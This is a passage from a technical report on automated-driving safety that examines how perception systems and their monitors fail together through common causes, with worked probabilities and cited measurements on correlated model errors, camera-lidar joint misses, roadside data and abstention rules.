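A common cause can make perception and its monitor fail together even if the two programs have nothing else in common. Suppose low sun shines into the camera 2% of the time, and perception and the monitor each fail in 40% of those cases and 0.2% of the others, or about 1% overall. Even if their failures are otherwise independent, both fail in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases with low sun, which is about 1 in 310 of all cases. If their failures were fully independent, both would fail in only 1 in 10,000 cases, less than a thirtieth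 as often.

Learned models can also fail together because they find the same pictures difficult. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks with different data, designs and starting values to classify small images. Even the most dissimilar networks had errors with a correlation ρ of nearly 0.6. For two components with the same failure rate p,

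P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.6, this probability is about 1 in 166, slightly worse than with a monitor that misses half of the perception failures. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks less accurate. The networks all performed the same simple task, so the figure may be too pessimistic for a monitor that judges visibility while the main system looks for pedestrians.

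Using a model from another company as the monitor doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The questions were not about driving, and the figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong at the same time, but a shared mistake is especially hard to detect by comparing answers.

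A monitor that reads the main model's internal values can catch a smaller share of errors when images are noisy, which is when it is most needed. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, such a monitor caught about 20% of the detector's errors on ordinary images, but only 12% with light noise and 6% with medium noise.

### Adding a different physical sensor

As Drive Pilot illustrates, radar can reveal that fog has impaired a camera. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that radar and camera errors can be completely uncorrelated, since the metal objects that confuse radar probably don't affect cameras. The paper acknowledges that bad weather impairs both cameras and lidar, but says they tend to make different mistakes, because a camera may miss an object while lidar may detect one that isn't there.

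The engineering would be much easier if sensing channels failed independently. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calculates the joint failure rate of two independent channels as p², where p is the failure rate of each. Each channel could then fail as often as 1 time in 224 and still meet a joint rate of 2 in 100,000, which the article takes as roughly the human crash probability. The article also notes that the traditional approach of merging camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the surroundings doesn't create independent channels.

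In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of how often a camera and a lidar fail together. They ran one detector on camera images and another on lidar data from the same drives, then recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found.

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both would miss if independent |
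|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The lidar detector missed 40% of all objects, but 58% of those that the camera detector missed. Distance explains part of this, since faraway objects are hard for both to detect. But even within 10 m, joint misses were almost twice as common as they would be if the detectors failed independently.

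The second sensor still helped a lot, because the lidar detector found 42% of the objects that the camera detector missed. The miss rates are high partly because a detection counted only if it overlapped the object's true position closely enough. They also depend on the two detectors used. The study didn't include radar, whose misses in fog should be more independent of a camera's.

Extra sensors don't protect against every common-cause failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns about software that freezes or delays data before the system combines it. It also describes calibration faults, which make sensors disagree about an object's position even though each appears to work properly.

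The hardware adds cost, and the designer needs a rule for handling conflicting sensor readings. Radar also can't take over every check. For example, it can't detect faded lane markings.

### Using information from outside the car

A weather service doesn't depend on the car's camera, so it can report fog even when a dirty windscreen keeps the camera from detecting it. But Waymo's flood closures showed that such information can be late or too coarse. Maghsoumi and colleagues list conditions that weather services may miss, including local fog banks, brief dust plumes, and snow that stays on the road after the snowfall ends.

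Roadside cameras can fill some of these gaps. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) combines images from New York State's traffic cameras with forecast data to classify roads as dry, wet, snowy or severely snowy, with separate classes for poor visibility and an obstructed camera. The paper gives particular attention to camera sites absent from the training data, because the state would need the model to work on thousands of cameras.

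Dirt on the car's sensors doesn't affect a roadside camera, which also usually faces the sun at a different angle. But the camera may share other weaknesses, such as a learned classifier that mistakes a wet road for a dry one at night. Coverage is also limited. If roadside cameras cover 30% of the places where perception fails and the network detects 90% of the problems there, it catches 27% of the failures overall. For a car whose own monitor misses half of its perception failures, that would reduce the rate of undetected failures from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 274, assuming the network's coverage and mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's mistakes.

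### Giving the monitor an easier task

Fog may be easier to detect than a pedestrian in it, because fog changes the whole picture while a distant pedestrian covers a few pixels. The fog that makes perception fail is then also what the monitor detects, so the common cause helps the monitor. After adaptation, Maghsoumi and colleagues' networks recognised at least 96% of the foggy street scenes, but they were unreliable in clear weather. The speed of Ouattara and colleagues' small networks suggests that such a monitor could need little computing power.

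*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that relates perception errors to operating conditions that people can understand. On recorded driving data, the monitor increased safety more than other recent monitors while keeping the system available. Engineers can also see which conditions make perception unreliable, which helps them judge whether the monitor's rules make sense.

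A test of simple image properties can be far too cautious. When Dario and colleagues brightened the runway images slightly, their test caught 85% of the detector's errors but also rejected 80% of the images that the detector handled correctly.

Even if weather and lighting are easy to recognise, a monitor that checks only for them will miss perception failures with other causes. Suppose 60% of perception failures happen in fog, rain or glare, and the monitor recognises those conditions 99% of the time. The other 40% involve things like an oddly shaped trailer on a clear day, which the monitor never reports. It then misses 0.6 × 1% + 40% = 40.6% of all perception failures. If perception fails in 1 of 100 cases, perception and the monitor both fail in about 1 of 246. Recognising fog, rain and glare perfectly would only reduce that to 1 in 250.

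### Treating "unsure" as outside

A designer can require the monitor to report "outside" whenever it isn't sure. This turns some missed exits into correct alarms, but only if the model is uncertain in the cases it would otherwise get wrong.

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests this with pairs of matched driving questions, one with enough evidence for an answer and one without. A model passes a pair only if it answers the first correctly and declines to answer the second. On the benchmark's cross-view recovery questions, Gemma-4-12B declined in 99% of the cases with weak evidence, but also in 45% of those with strong evidence. Molmo2-ER declined in 97% and 80%, respectively.

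On questions about motion, Gemma answered 55% of the time when it should have declined. The other four models passed at most 3% of the pairs. So the same model can be too cautious about one kind of question and overconfident about another, which means its designers would have to test the rule separately for each condition in the ODD.

The prompt also affects whether the monitor errs toward "inside" or "outside". Ünal and colleagues promised their models rewards for correct detections and penalties for wrong ones, to discourage guessing. That makes sense for building a catalogue of road features, but if a monitor takes a missing "fog" label to mean that there is no fog, it will default to "inside" whenever the model is uncertain and leaves the label out. A safer prompt would ask whether the picture shows that the road ahead is free of fog, and the monitor would treat anything except a confident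 yes as "outside".

The rule also makes the automated system available less often. Suppose it catches half of the joint failures in the earlier example, reducing them from 1 in 200 cases to 1 in 400, but also makes the monitor report "outside" in 5% of the cases where perception works. In 10,000 cases, it prevents 25 joint failures and causes 495 false alarms. As with other alarms, whether this is worthwhile depends on how the car responds.

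### Measuring joint failures directly

Engineers can also measure m itself by collecting cases in which perception failed, according to a reference that doesn't depend on the car's perception, and counting how many the monitor missed.

A company that has collected even 20 independent perception failures can find out whether dependence on perception badly compromises its monitor. A monitor that misses half of all perception failures has about a one-in-a-million chance of catching all 20, while one that misses only 1% has an 82% chance.

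Showing that dependence is weak takes far more data. By the sample-size formula used earlier for simulated exits, the engineers need 299 perception failures with no misses to show with 95% confidence that m is below 1%. If perception fails once in 100 cases, they have to examine about 30,000 cases to find that many failures. If they could assume independence, Gottschalk and colleagues' method would need only 369 cases for each component, so such a safety argument depends mostly on that assumption.

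The runway experiment measured how often three monitors missed the same errors. The monitor of operating conditions missed 77% of the detector's errors, while the image test and the monitor of model behaviour each missed about 80%. If their misses were independent, all three would have missed the same 49% of errors. They actually missed the same 52%, so the monitors were close to independent on ordinary images.

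An average over ordinary images can hide a common cause of failure that is rare in the data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends splitting the data by common cause and estimating failure rates separately for each. In the low-sun example, this would reveal the 40% failure rates. According to the framework, it is hard to estimate how strongly rare failures depend on each other.

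Labelling is affordable at this scale. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that it costs €0.78 to €22.50 per image, depending on the detail, so 30,000 images would cost between about €23,000 and €675,000. Labelling becomes unaffordable when the failure rate to be demonstrated is much lower. They estimated that direct statistical proof that perception causes far fewer deaths than human drivers do would require more than €1 trillion of labelling.
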